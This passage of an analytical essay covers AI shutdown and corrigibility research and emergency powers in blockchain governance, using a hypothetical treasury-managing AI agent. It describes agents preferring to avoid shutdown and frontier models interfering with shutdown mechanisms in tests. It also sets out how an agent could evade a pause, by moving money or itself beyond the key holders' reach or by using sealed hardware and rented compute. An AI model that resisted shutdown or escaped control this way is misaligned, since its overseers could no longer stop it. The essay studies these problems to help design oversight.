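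Rewarding the machine for stopping creates other problems. If the reward is large, even a working machine shuts itself down to get it and does nothing useful. Designers could instead set the reward equal to what the machine expects to get from carrying on, which should leave it indifferent. But a trivial benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing its hardware for something else, would then be enough to make it carry on. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes this indifference as nearly impossible to balance.

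Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the machine even when the machine's aims, beliefs or list of possible actions contain serious errors. The machine should have no reason to remove the module and some slight reason to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not design one.

### When each side knows something different

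Even if the agent's aims are right and the human reasons perfectly, she may not know what the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant helps someone delete files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two versions the code it has received was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides want the same result. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

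| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This policy averages 1 over all four cases. The two do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking, since the worst result is a harmless failure, and asks only about the new code, which can crash her computer. This plan averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 7/4. It is the best plan for both of them, and under it the assistant bypasses her half the time.

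She also gains when the assistant acts on its own initiative, so it is not rebelling against her. The example shows that a rule of always asking loses some value, in this case three quarters of a point. An operator might gladly accept that loss to keep a dependable way of stopping the assistant.

If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could allow only the two good combinations, and always asking would be worth 2, the most the game can yield. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. But partial measures, such as giving the human better information or letting the assistant send a message too short to hold everything it knows, sometimes make it optimal for the assistant to defer less.

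For the treasury agent, this supports a duty to report fully rather than slightly more often. The proof also assumes that both sides have the same aims, so the assistant has no reason to lie. The engineer reading a possibly hijacked agent's records can't rely on that assumption.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest these requirements conflict for a wide class of agents.

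Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Its choice affects nothing else. He assumes six things about the agent's preferences over lotteries, which are sets of possible futures with a probability attached to each.

- Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- It looks at least one step ahead and judges an action by what it expects to choose or get next.
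- Other things equal, it does not care whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent to shifting probability from one to the other.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a better chance of X and a smaller chance of Y.

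An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome without a press, and to get it pressed if it prefers the outcome with one. For example, the treasury agent might expect to earn depositors 5 million dollars if it keeps running and nothing if it stops. The chance of a press is 10 percent if the agent leaves the button alone and 2 percent if it interferes. Interfering raises the expected earnings from 4.5 million to 4.9 million dollars, so the agent interferes.

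This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem implies that useful agents can rarely lack such a preference. The theorem keeps the assumptions that other options don't matter and that preferences are transitive, as in the fifth condition above. It adds Completeness, which says that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

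Thornley imagines an agent that discovers up to five facts during either a short life or a long one. For a given length of life, it prefers more facts. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one, it must prefer four in a short life to two in a long one. Each life can therefore tie with at most one life of the other length. Of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one, at most 6 can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

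The third theorem addresses the hope that an agent will find interfering with its shutdown button too much trouble. Thornley again assumes Completeness, transitivity and preferences that do not depend on what other options are available. He also assumes that the agent cares only about when the button is pressed and how well it does at each step, and that it will sometimes accept less now for more later. Suppose it would rather earn 5 now and 8 later than 6 in both periods, and would rather earn 6 in both periods than earn 6 and then shut down. Then it must prefer 5 and 8 to 6 followed by shutdown, so it would give up 1 now to keep running. The more patient the agent, the more it would give up, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful for managing money.

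### Is a request to stop a reason to stop?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof of the first theorem but thinks it overlooks how a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk than drop it, yet drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone has asked, because the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes is also unlikely to be indifferent between obeying a request and frustrating it, so it would not meet Thornley's condition about interference.

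Thornley anticipates part of this. He doubts that engineers could confirm that an agent's trained dislike of interfering was strong and general enough to hold in every likely situation. Thorstad replies that such training is needed only if the agent would otherwise be prepared to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who beg it to stop, which nobody has shown.

This is a fair criticism of predictions of catastrophe. But an operator designing an emergency power intends it for the case in which the agent's concern for people has failed. Carey's faulty machine would not treat a request as evidence of anything. Some frontier models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism in tests to finish a task, though Thorstad rightly warns against inferring from such limited tests what they would do if continuing meant catastrophe.

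### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's theorems also help designers narrow their search, since an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions. He has chosen to explore violations of Completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences has gaps, which are pairs of options where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Unlike indifference, a gap can remain when one option improves slightly. Suppose the treasury agent has no preference between running for a month and earning 5, and running for a year and earning 40. If it were indifferent, raising the 40 to 41 would make it prefer the year. With a gap, it still has no preference at 41, so it has no motive to secure the longer run.

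The proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. The treasury agent would still prefer a profitable month to an unprofitable one, but it would have no preference about how many months it gets. Thorstad describes tests by Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The researchers rewarded agents for making each possible length equally likely and for collecting as many coins as possible within the resulting length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

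Thorstad objects that this training can make an agent forgo large rewards. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary learning agent presses it and collects every coin, while the specially trained agent chooses between the short and long runs at random, and would do so even if the long run held a million coins. A treasury agent trained this way might also choose at random whether to make a repair that would keep the market running for another year. The training removes the agent's reason to fight for a longer run, but the agent will still extend some runs because it chooses at random.

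### Learning from interruptions

Stopping an agent that learns as it works can also distort what it learns. If the engineer halts the agent whenever it buys a certain asset during her shift, the agent may learn that the asset is bad, or that it is better to buy after she goes home.

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) worked out when learning is safe from this effect. They treat a stop as an outside force that temporarily changes the agent's behavior. With some limits on how often stops occur, *off-policy* methods such as Q-learning learn the same best behavior as they would without stops. These methods estimate the reward the best available actions would bring, even while the agent is doing something else. An *on-policy* method estimates the value of the agent's actual behavior, including the stops, so it can learn to avoid them.

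This result is useful for choosing how to train the treasury agent, but it does not cover an agent that already understands what the switch does and plans accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the two results as complementary, since theirs concerns whether the best behavior includes allowing a stop, while Orseau and Armstrong's concerns whether stops interfere with learning it.

### Putting the stop command first

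*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows why no fixed penalty for disobedience is large enough to make an agent always obey a stop command. The paper uses a bonus for obeying, which has the same effect as a penalty for disobeying. Suppose finishing a task is worth at most 10 to the agent and obeying a stop command earns a bonus of 15. With one task left, the agent obeys. With two left, carrying on is worth up to 20, so it ignores the command. A bonus of 1,000 fails once there are more than 100 tasks left. The bonus has to grow with the amount of work, which has no obvious limit for an agent running a market.

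An infinite bonus would make the agent obey but leave it useless at its job. Once the agent has earned the bonus, a task worth 3 and a task worth 8 both bring its total to infinity, so it cannot tell which is better.

Benavoli and colleagues solve this by ranking the two considerations instead of adding them up, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. The agent first compares options by whether they comply with the command and considers the task only among equally compliant options, so no amount of work can outweigh a stop. This ranking abandons the usual assumption that enough of a small good always outweighs a large one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result, that no single reward signal for an agent to maximize can meet all five criteria in a standard definition of accepting correction across the whole class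 of problems the paper considers.

The agent must also care about what the human has asked for, because if it valued stopping for its own sake, it would try to get itself stopped. Benavoli and colleagues warn that an agent may learn this badly from examples. If the examples don't record whether the person wanted a stop, the agent learns to favor whichever outcome was more common. They think it is more sensible to build in the priority and let the agent learn only about the tasks.

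Absolute rules are hard to apply under uncertainty. *Absolutist AI* points out that a machine with an absolute rule against killing might never drive a car, because any journey carries some risk. The paper considers a stop command easier, since its meaning is fairly clear and engineers can prepare for the result, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But an agent that cannot be certain of receiving every command might spend the whole treasury on slightly better reception, because no amount of money could outweigh even a tiny gain in obedience. The paper adds that a system will look for loopholes in its duties, so designers still have to define the duty precisely and train it in properly. Perez finds that engineering work on resistance to being stopped has made real progress but has not produced a robust solution.

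### A stop that needs no consent

An agent's decision to obey a stop instruction is separate from the stop itself. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally distinguishes the two, and counts a system as shut down only if any subagents have stopped too. If the engineer tells the treasury agent to stop investing, whether it stops depends on its aims, its confidence and what it thinks of her judgment. If she revokes its permission to invest, those factors matter only if the agent can get the permission back.

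Narrow powers depend more than broad ones on a stop that works without the agent's cooperation. Cutting the power to every server leaves an uncooperative agent few ways to resist, but blocking new loans against one asset for 72 hours leaves it running, with its funds, its tools and time to find a way around the block. An operator that has to rely on the agent's cooperation will therefore be tempted to claim a larger power than it needs. A power limited to one asset and 72 hours is realistic only if the lending contract itself rejects those loans, whatever the agent signs.

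Like Carey's machine that avoids its own button, the treasury agent could evade a pause before it begins by moving its money to a market that the key holders cannot reach, or by moving itself to infrastructure without the switch. To prevent this, the treasury's contract would have to limit in advance where the money can go, and the operator would need similar control over where the agent runs. These restrictions apply all the time, so even a narrow emergency power takes away some of the agent's independence outside emergencies.

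It still helps if the agent has reason to accept a stop, because it is then less likely to search for gaps in the contract. Key holders therefore have a practical reason to use the power carefully. An agent that is 90 percent sure of its investments would accept a pause from key holders who are wrong one time in ten, but not from those who are wrong one time in four. Strict triggers and honest reviews can keep the error rate low but cannot limit the agent's confidence, and an agent that is 99 percent sure would bypass even key holders who are wrong only one time in ten.

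## What an emergency power costs, who should hold it and when it should lapse

Someone still has to order a stop, even if it works without the agent's consent. If one engineer can order it alone, she can act within minutes, but depositors have to trust her at all times. If all the depositors must vote first, no single person has that much power, but a thief may empty the treasury before the vote closes.

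Elem and Talmon lay out the choices in a grid, with their five scopes as rows and three kinds of holder as columns: key holders, a council and a general vote. The examples below come from blockchains, lending markets and issuers of digital coins.

| Scope | Key holders | Council | General vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Validators halt BNB Chain, 2022 | Validators coordinate after the Poly Network theft, 2021 | Ethereum rewrites its ledger after a theft, 2016 |
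| Asset | Tether blocks addresses that hold its coin | Gnosis's bridge board stops outflows of major tokens, 2025 | Yearn approves the destruction of stolen tokens, 2025 |
| Application | Balancer's team pauses its newer pools, 2025 | Aave's guardians can pause the market | MakerDAO's emergency shutdown, since withdrawn |
| Function | Fei and Rari pause borrowing, 2022 | Aave's guardians can pause one asset's pool | MakerDAO changes its coin exchange, 2023 |
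| Account | Sonic freezes suspected attackers, 2025 | Flow restricts 1,060 addresses, 2025 | Sui's stakeholders approve a recovery, 2025 |

One incident can involve two cells. Elem and Talmon treat the Sui validators' freeze as a council's act and the later recovery as the result of a vote. The treasury agent's company could split its powers the same way, letting one engineer stop new loans against a single asset and reserving anything broader for a larger group.

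### Pricing the three kinds of holder

To compare holders, Elem and Talmon add up what each would cost:

Expected cost = standing cost + Σ *p* × (containment time × damage rate + disruption)

The standing cost is the loss of trust or value that a power causes by existing, even if nobody uses it. The sum runs over incident types, each with its own probability *p* and damage rate. Disruption is the one-time harm that an intervention does to uninvolved users.

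Suppose the treasury agent has a 5 percent chance each year of an incident that costs 10,000 dollars a minute until stopped, and that any intervention causes 100,000 dollars of disruption. Key holders need 30 minutes to stop it, a council 75 minutes and a general vote three days. Depositors trust the key holders least, so giving them the power costs 200,000 dollars a year even if they never use it, against 80,000 for the council and 10,000 for the vote. All the inputs are invented, though the times for the key holders and the council are close to what Elem and Talmon measured.

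With key holders in charge, an incident costs 30 × 10,000 + 100,000 = 400,000 dollars. Five percent of that is 20,000 dollars, and adding the standing cost of 200,000 dollars gives a total of 220,000 dollars. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Holder | Standing cost a year | Expected incident cost a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 200,000 | 20,000 | 220,000 |
| Council | 80,000 | 42,500 | 122,500 |
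| General vote | 10,000 | 1,005,000 | 1,015,000 |
| Nobody | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A three-day vote does slightly worse than having no emergency power. A thief taking 10,000 dollars a minute empties a treasury of 20 million dollars in about 33 hours, before the vote ends, so the vote adds disruption without saving any money. The table caps the loss at 20 million dollars. The published formula has no cap and would give a loss of 43.2 million dollars, more than twice what the treasury holds.

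The council is cheaper here only because the theft is slow. If losses exceed about 53,000 dollars a minute, the key holders are cheaper, because acting 45 minutes sooner saves more than their extra standing cost. Above about 587,000 dollars a minute, the council is cheaper again, because the treasury would be empty within 34 minutes and the key holders would act too late to save much.

A *flash loan* attack is faster than any of this. A thief borrows a huge sum, uses it to exploit a flaw and repays it, all within a single transaction. Elem and Talmon say such attacks need the fastest holders, but even a 30-minute response is too slow to stop a single transaction. A check that runs before the transaction has a better chance. Elem and Talmon describe one such system, Phylax's Credible Layer, in which developers specify states that should never occur. The party that orders the network's transactions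 simulates each one and drops any that would lead to a forbidden state. The treasury's developers could forbid any transaction that sends more than a million dollars to an unfamiliar account, but the check would not stop an attack that leads to a state they hadn't thought to forbid.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for abuse. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone steals the holders' keys or the holders collude. If the keys can only pause the market, the likely damage is needless disruption, which costs 1,000 dollars a year on average. If the keys can also replace the code, the thief or the colluding holders can take the whole treasury, and the average cost is 200,000 dollars a year, as much as the key holders' entire standing cost. Depositors may already have counted some of this risk, since fear of abuse is one reason they distrust an override,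 but they can do so only if they know what the keys can do.

Both halves of the formula also have to cover the same period. Elem and Talmon calculate the standing cost as a percentage taken off a protocol's market value. A fall in market value happens once, while the risk of incidents recurs every year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a one-time fall of 200,000 dollars is equivalent to 20,000 a year. If the standing costs in the example were one-time falls, the key holders would cost 40,000 dollars a year and the council 50,500, which reverses the ranking, so a company could in good faith get either answer from the same figures.

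Narrowing the power saves little in this calculation. If the council could block one asset instead of the whole market, the cost of disruption might fall from 100,000 dollars to 20,000, but with a 5 percent annual chance of an incident, the expected saving is only 4,000 dollars a year. A narrower power is worth more if it also lowers the standing cost by making depositors less wary.

The formula does not help decide how long a pause may last. Elem and Talmon treat disruption as a single shock because, they argue, a three-hour pause does not affect three times as many people as a one-hour pause. That seems fair for pauses of a few hours, but much less plausible when a pause prevents a borrower from repaying for a month.

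### Can sentiment measure the standing cost?

The standing cost largely determines the ranking, and it is the hardest input to observe. Elem and Talmon multiply it by (1 − *s*), where *s* is the average sentiment of online posts about interventions, on a scale from −1 to +1. They scored 271 posts with VADER, a program that rates text mainly by looking up its words in a list.

Sentiment averaged +0.028, which lowers the standing cost by about 3 percent, from 200,000 dollars to 194,400 for the key holders. Even this small reduction depends on the averaging method. The +0.028 is the mean of ten group averages, one of which covers only three posts, and weighting every post equally gives about +0.007. For the key holders to match the council in the example, sentiment would have to average about +0.81, but the most favorable group of posts averaged only +0.236.

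A word list is also a poor guide to what people think of a pause. Someone who writes that a pause stopped a terrible attack is praising it in mostly negative words. And the posts were written around the time of the interventions, while depositors bear the standing cost in quiet years too. People who kept their money out because of the override probably don't post.

Elem and Talmon say these results validate the adjustment, but they never compare sentiment with a loss of value. They caution that the standing cost is better used as an aid to thinking than as a quantity anyone can observe with confidence. A better test would track deposits in similar markets before and after one of them adds or gives up an override.

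The standing cost may even be negative for some depositors. Elem and Talmon expect that a strong override could raise the value of networks built for regulated uses. A pension fund, for example, might put money in the treasury agent's market only because somebody can pause it. Their adjustment cannot capture a negative cost, because (1 − *s*) never falls below zero.

### Councils at work

Some of the best-documented emergency councils protect Ethereum's layer-2 networks, or *rollups*. Rollups lower transaction costs by processing transactions away from Ethereum's main ledger and then posting the results to it. Users' funds are held in contracts on Ethereum, which a council can often replace in an emergency.

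*Security Councils in Practice* (2026), by L2BEAT, a research group that tracks and rates rollups, compares several of these councils from first-hand experience. Holders of Arbitrum's token elect its twelve council members for one-year terms, and nine must sign. Almost all of them can check a proposed change with their own tools, so L2BEAT thinks it would be very hard to get them to sign a malicious one. These checks take time, and the council needs at least 24 hours on average. In the treasury example, a council that slow would cost about 805,000 dollars a year instead of 122,500.

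L2BEAT therefore recommends separating the power to pause from the power to repair. On Optimism, another rollup, the foundation behind the network can pause it immediately. The pause expires after six months, and the foundation cannot pause again without the council's approval. The council can also lift the pause early and revoke the foundation's right to pause. Six months would be far too long for a lending market, but the treasury agent's company could copy the structure with a 72-hour limit. If the company could pause within 30 minutes, and depositors minded this no more than the council's power, the yearly cost would fall to 100,000 dollars.

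Separating the pause from the repair also protects the council from false alarms. L2BEAT warns that an attacker could manufacture an emergency to rush members into signing something harmful. Once the market is paused, members can take a day to read the repair before signing it.

Scroll, a third rollup, chose a technically capable council of twelve. The operator could still adjust some fees without the council's approval, and during one incident it raised them repeatedly over six days. The council was formally responsible for protecting users from abuse but could not monitor those changes. The operator later dissolved the council without a vote. A company keeps most of its power if it can dismiss its key holders whenever they disagree with it. L2BEAT argues that dissolving a council should require a vote and at least 30 days' notice.

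### Giving up the override in stages

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* describes how a rollup can give up its overrides gradually. Every rollup it rates has a *proof system*, code that determines whether the results the rollup posts are correct. The stages differ in who can overrule that code.

- At Stage 0, a small group can overrule the proof system.
- At Stage 1, bugs aside, nobody can block a withdrawal indefinitely or force through a false one without control of at least 75 percent of a council. The council must have at least eight members, and L2BEAT counts several addresses belonging to one organization as one. Anyone else who changes the code must first give users seven days to leave.
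- At Stage 2, the council may intervene only when the ledger itself can show an error, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. Users get at least 30 days to leave before any other change they don't want.

Some rollups accept posted results unless someone challenges them in time. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* of April 2026 cut the minimum challenge period at Stage 1 from seven days to five. The longer period protects against a malicious majority of Ethereum's validators, but L2BEAT reasoned that Stage 1 users already accept a more likely threat, a council that can change the code instantly. The Stage 2 minimum is still seven days.

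A council can also end up doing routine work, just as an operator can start using a pause for ordinary business. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* gives the example of Starknet, where three of the council's twelve members can step in if the normal operator fails or censors users. L2BEAT had noticed more projects relying on their councils this way and losing interest in strengthening their proof systems. It proposed a "walkaway test", under which the Stage 1 guarantee must hold even if the council never acts again. A reply on Starknet's forum, *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, objected that independence from the council should be a Stage 2 requirement.

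The test is useful for the treasury agent whatever its stage. If the market would stop working within a month of the key holders disappearing, the key holders are running it.

### When each stage is safest

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who first suggested rating rollups by stages, calculates which stage is safest for a given quality of code in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025). He assumes that each council member independently has a 10 percent chance of being "broken", through a stolen key, a lost key or bad intentions. A broken member always makes the wrong choice about whether to sign.

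In a council of eight where six must sign, an attacker needs six broken members to take control. If each member independently has a 10 percent chance of being broken, the chance of exactly six is 28 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9², and adding the chances of seven and eight brings the total to about 0.0023 percent. But three broken members are enough to stop the council from acting, because the other five cannot reach six signatures. The chance of at least three is about 3.8 percent, so this council is roughly 1,600 times as likely to be unable to act as to act wrongly.

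Buterin's Stage 0 network has a council of seven, any four of whom can overrule the code, so the network fails if four members are broken, whatever the code does. A Stage 1 network fails if six of its eight council members are broken, or if the code fails while the council cannot act. A Stage 2 network, in his simplified version, fails whenever the code does. On these assumptions, Stage 1 is safest if the code's chance of failure is between about 0.0024 percent and 7.1 percent. Stage 0 is safest if the chance is higher, and Stage 2 is safest if it is lower, because the council is then a greater danger than the code.

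The result changes considerably if council members can fail together, as they may if they use the same wallet software, work for the same company or answer to the same court. Suppose the code has a 1 percent chance of failing, and a single event has a 1 percent chance of making every council member fail at once.

| Stage | Chance of failure if members break independently | With a 1 percent chance that all break together |
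|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27% | 1.27% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| 2 | 1.00% | 1.00% |

When members break independently, Stage 1 is about 25 times as safe as Stage 2, but the added 1 percent chance of an event that compromises everyone removes that advantage. It raises the chance of wrongful control of the six-of-eight council more than 400-fold, to about 1 percent, while the chance that the council cannot act rises only from 3.8 to 4.8 percent. Requiring more signatures does little to protect against such an event.

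Buterin accepts that council members are not independent in practice, and concludes that Stages 1 and 2 are both more attractive than his chart suggests. L2BEAT reports that attackers often target people who hold shared keys, but that no attack on a security council has succeeded yet. That is encouraging, though the record covers only a few years and few councils.

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives accounts readable names, guards against one kind of correlated failure among its eight council members, any four of whom can act. ENS DAO's *[EP 6.45] [Social] Renewal of the Security Council* requires that no four share a jurisdiction, so no single country's courts can compel enough signatures. (A DAO is an organization whose token holders govern it by vote.) The lending market's seven key holders would need the same rule, and should probably not all use the same wallet software either.

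The usual objection to a high threshold is that six people cannot sign quickly enough in an emergency. Buterin would therefore let any one member delay withdrawals by a week or two while the others decide. But his assumptions imply a 57 percent chance that at least one of the eight members is broken, so somebody may well misuse that right. A member should be able to use it only once before the council reviews it. The delay would also do more harm in a lending market than on a rollup, because withdrawals from many rollups already take days, while depositors in the treasury agent's market may expect their money within minutes.

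### Fixed dates, conditions and renewals

A power to pause can end on a fixed date, when a condition is met, or whenever nobody renews it.

The ENS council's only power is to cancel a proposal that voters have approved but the system has not yet carried out. Voters created the council in 2024 because an attacker could have bought enough votes to seize the organization's treasury for less than the treasury was worth. They gave its power a two-year expiry, after which anyone could revoke it. alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*, explained that the main benefit of the expiry was that the power could be ended without the council's consent, since a captured council could cancel every proposal, including one to remove it.

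The two years were also meant to give ENS time to spread its voting power more widely and fix the underlying weakness. The deadline ensured that the power would be reviewed, but could not ensure that the weakness would be fixed. As the July 2026 expiry approached, ENS DAO judged that the threat had not changed, and voters renewed the power for another two years.

The renewal also replaces the council's contract with one whose term voters can extend in a single step, instead of having to deploy a new contract each time. The council still cannot extend its own term, which is the most important safeguard, but easier renewals may become routine, as Israel's did.

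A deadline can nevertheless be a good occasion to tighten the terms. katherine.eth, in *[EP 6.50] [Social] Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, proposed electing a successor council with a stricter mandate, a way to remove members who exceed it, and a threshold of five signatures instead of four. If each member fails independently with a probability of 10 percent, the higher threshold cuts the chance of wrongful control from about 0.50 percent to 0.04 percent. It also raises the chance that the council cannot act by the same amount, from about 0.04 percent to 0.50 percent.

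A pause power that ends on a fixed date can lapse before the system is safe. This happened at Balancer, where attackers exploited pools whose pause windows had expired. Elem and Talmon instead recommend conditional sunsets, under which a pause power ends only after the system meets security milestones. These might include formal verification (a mathematical proof that code meets its specification) or a long period in which nobody finds a critical bug despite rewards for doing so.

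The operator may have little reason to meet these conditions. By early 2026, according to the crypto news site ForkLog, most major rollups were still at Stage 1 and kept their councils. A few go further. The Defiant reported that Aztec, a privacy-focused network, claimed Stage 2 after revoking ownership of its main contract, so that no administrator could override it. But L2BEAT stresses that the stages measure decentralization, and that a team can easily launch a very unsafe project at Stage 2. Giving up an override is therefore poor evidence that it was safe to do so.

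The cost formula suggests that the council in the treasury example is worth having only if the yearly chance of an incident is above about 0.4 percent. Below that, its standing cost exceeds the losses it prevents. Buterin's threshold for giving up the council is much lower, at 0.0024 percent, because he counts only failures and leaves out the standing cost.

Experience alone can hardly show that either condition has been met. If a system runs for *n* years without an incident, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that its yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the risk is below 0.4 percent would therefore take more than 700 incident-free years, or one such year in each of more than 700 independent markets. Buterin's threshold, read as a yearly risk, would take more than 120,000 years. A sensible condition has to rely on proofs and independent checks as well as a clean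 record.

Elem and Talmon also recommend renewable mandates, under which a council loses its power unless others vote to continue it. This avoids a deadline that nobody can postpone and puts the burden on those who want to keep the power. However, renewal can become a habit. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each renewal would help, as would requiring every renewal to state what would make the next one unnecessary.

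An emergency power can also end after a single use. An emergency group of seven at StakeWise, another application on Ethereum, recovered 20.7 million dollars after the Balancer theft. The team then started a vote to renounce the powers the group had used. Renouncing such powers removes their ongoing drawbacks just when depositors have seen how far they reach, but it leaves nobody able to respond to the next flaw.

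### Certifying something that changes

These milestones all suit fixed code better than an AI agent. A smart contract that nobody can replace will run the same instructions next year, so a proof of its correctness remains valid, and each year without an incident adds evidence about the same code. An agent's behavior can change whenever the company installs a new model, connects a new tool or rewrites its instructions. It may also change as the agent accumulates notes about past trades.

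If the company replaces the model every six months, it would have to run a single version in about 1,400 markets at once to collect 700 years of experience with it. Even that would not be enough, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so if one mishandles a crash, they all may. A council whose members all fail together has the same problem.

Formal verification has a different limit because it needs an exact specification. Developers can specify that a contract never pays out more than it holds, but nobody can list every foolish investment, so there is no complete specification for checking the agent's judgment. Stage 2 has the same difficulty, because two contradictory proofs reveal an error, but two sensible advisers can disagree about an investment without either being wrong.

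The company can do better by certifying the limits around the agent. A fixed contract might cap the treasury's exposure to any one asset, restrict where money can go and limit interest rates. Developers can verify those rules whatever model makes the decisions. Once they have verified them and the contracts have survived a long public search for bugs, the company could give up its right to replace the contracts.

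Its power to stop the agent should last longer, as a renewable mandate. A one-year term would be reasonable, with an earlier review whenever the company changes the model, adds a tool or lets the agent manage much more money. An agent that learns continuously has no clear moment of change, so its reviews have to follow a fixed schedule. Depositors, rather than the company, should vote on the renewal. Between votes they would know that the agent can at worst lose money within the contract's limits. If those limits are tight enough, depositors might eventually let the power to stop the agent lapse too, even if nobody has certified its judgment.

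## Agents built so that their operators cannot stop them

Some developers launch agents that their operators cannot override, or at least advertise them that way, without waiting for a proof or a clean record. To do the same, the company with the treasury agent would have to put the agent's keys where its own staff cannot reach them, move the agent off its own servers and give up its right to replace the market's contracts. The night engineer would then be unable to stop the transfer, however bad it looked.

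### What makes an agent hard to override

Keys are safest from the operator inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) explains that this environment checks a program before starting it, hides the program's memory from the rest of the machine, protects input channels and encrypts what it stores. It also allows *remote attestation*, in which a signed proof lets anyone check from a distance which program is running. If the treasury agent's only keys were inside, the company could not sign for the agent, and depositors could check that nobody had swapped the program.

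The seal protects what is inside the processor, but it does not keep the machine switched on. Users also have to trust the manufacturer, which might have kept a copy of the private key, and attackers may still find a way into the hardware, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

Renting computing power makes the agent less dependent on any one machine. Some networks pay people around the world in tokens to run other people's programs. Anyone can use these networks without approval, so there is no customer account for a provider to suspend. If the program is sealed, the owner of the machine cannot see what it does.

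Smart contracts without an administrator are "unstoppable" in the sense that their rules are fixed. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent whose developers, on 2 August 2026, irreversibly gave up the right to change its on-chain programs. Neither they nor the host can now alter the rules that govern how the agent's record advances. But an operator who holds the agent's key can still act as the agent, and harmful inputs that satisfy the rules can still shape what it does later.

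### Sovereignty as a matter of degree

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) calls an agent sovereign to the extent that no single party can end its operation. The term implies no claim to rightful authority, and it differs from Schmitt's use, in which the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception.

They argue that this kind of sovereignty comes from the infrastructure and varies with its *hardness*, or how well it resists intervention or collapse. An agent rests on several layers: physical cables, internet protocols, a blockchain, a network of rented machines and a sealed processor. Hardness increases when many independent machines run the system, only the agent holds its keys, no single party can change the code or rules, and the agent has enough money to keep paying its running costs.

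Sovereignty in this sense is separate from autonomy. An agent on an ordinary cloud service may make every decision itself and still stop running when the provider ends the contract. A simple program on a blockchain may be impossible for anyone to stop, even though it only follows three fixed rules.

Hu and Rong write that an agent inherits protection from every layer but remains vulnerable to a failure at any of them. The vulnerability matters more in practice, because an agent is about as hard to stop as the least replaceable thing it depends on. Suppose the treasury agent has sealed keys and permanent contracts but makes its decisions by calling a language model that one company serves. That company can stop the agent from making decisions by refusing its requests, however resilient the blockchain is.

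Hu and Rong also overstate how hard it is to intervene at some layers. The validators of Sui and VeChain have blocked particular accounts, although Hu and Rong write that validators cannot single out particular contracts without breaking the protocol's rules.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is much less independent than its reputation suggests. Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, built it from an openly available Llama model and let it post on X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That autumn, crypto traders created a token called GOAT in response to its posts and sent it some of the tokens. Their price rose, and the press called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

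Hu and Rong write that Truth Terminal operated its social media account autonomously and secured Andreessen's money independently. CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, however, describes Ayrey as the "human operator" of a system with "limited autonomy" to post. In it, he says he selects branches of the model's output and steers toward the novel ones. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* reports his claim that it writes its posts without his intervention. Both can be true if the model writes every word and he chooses which continuation to pursue, but that choice would give him a good deal of control over what appears.

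Ayrey had even more control over the money. IQ.wiki quotes him as saying in October 2024 that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar body. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* reported that the agent could not yet sign transactions. Ayrey sold the agent's holdings of another token, Fartcoin, to a private buyer, according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*.

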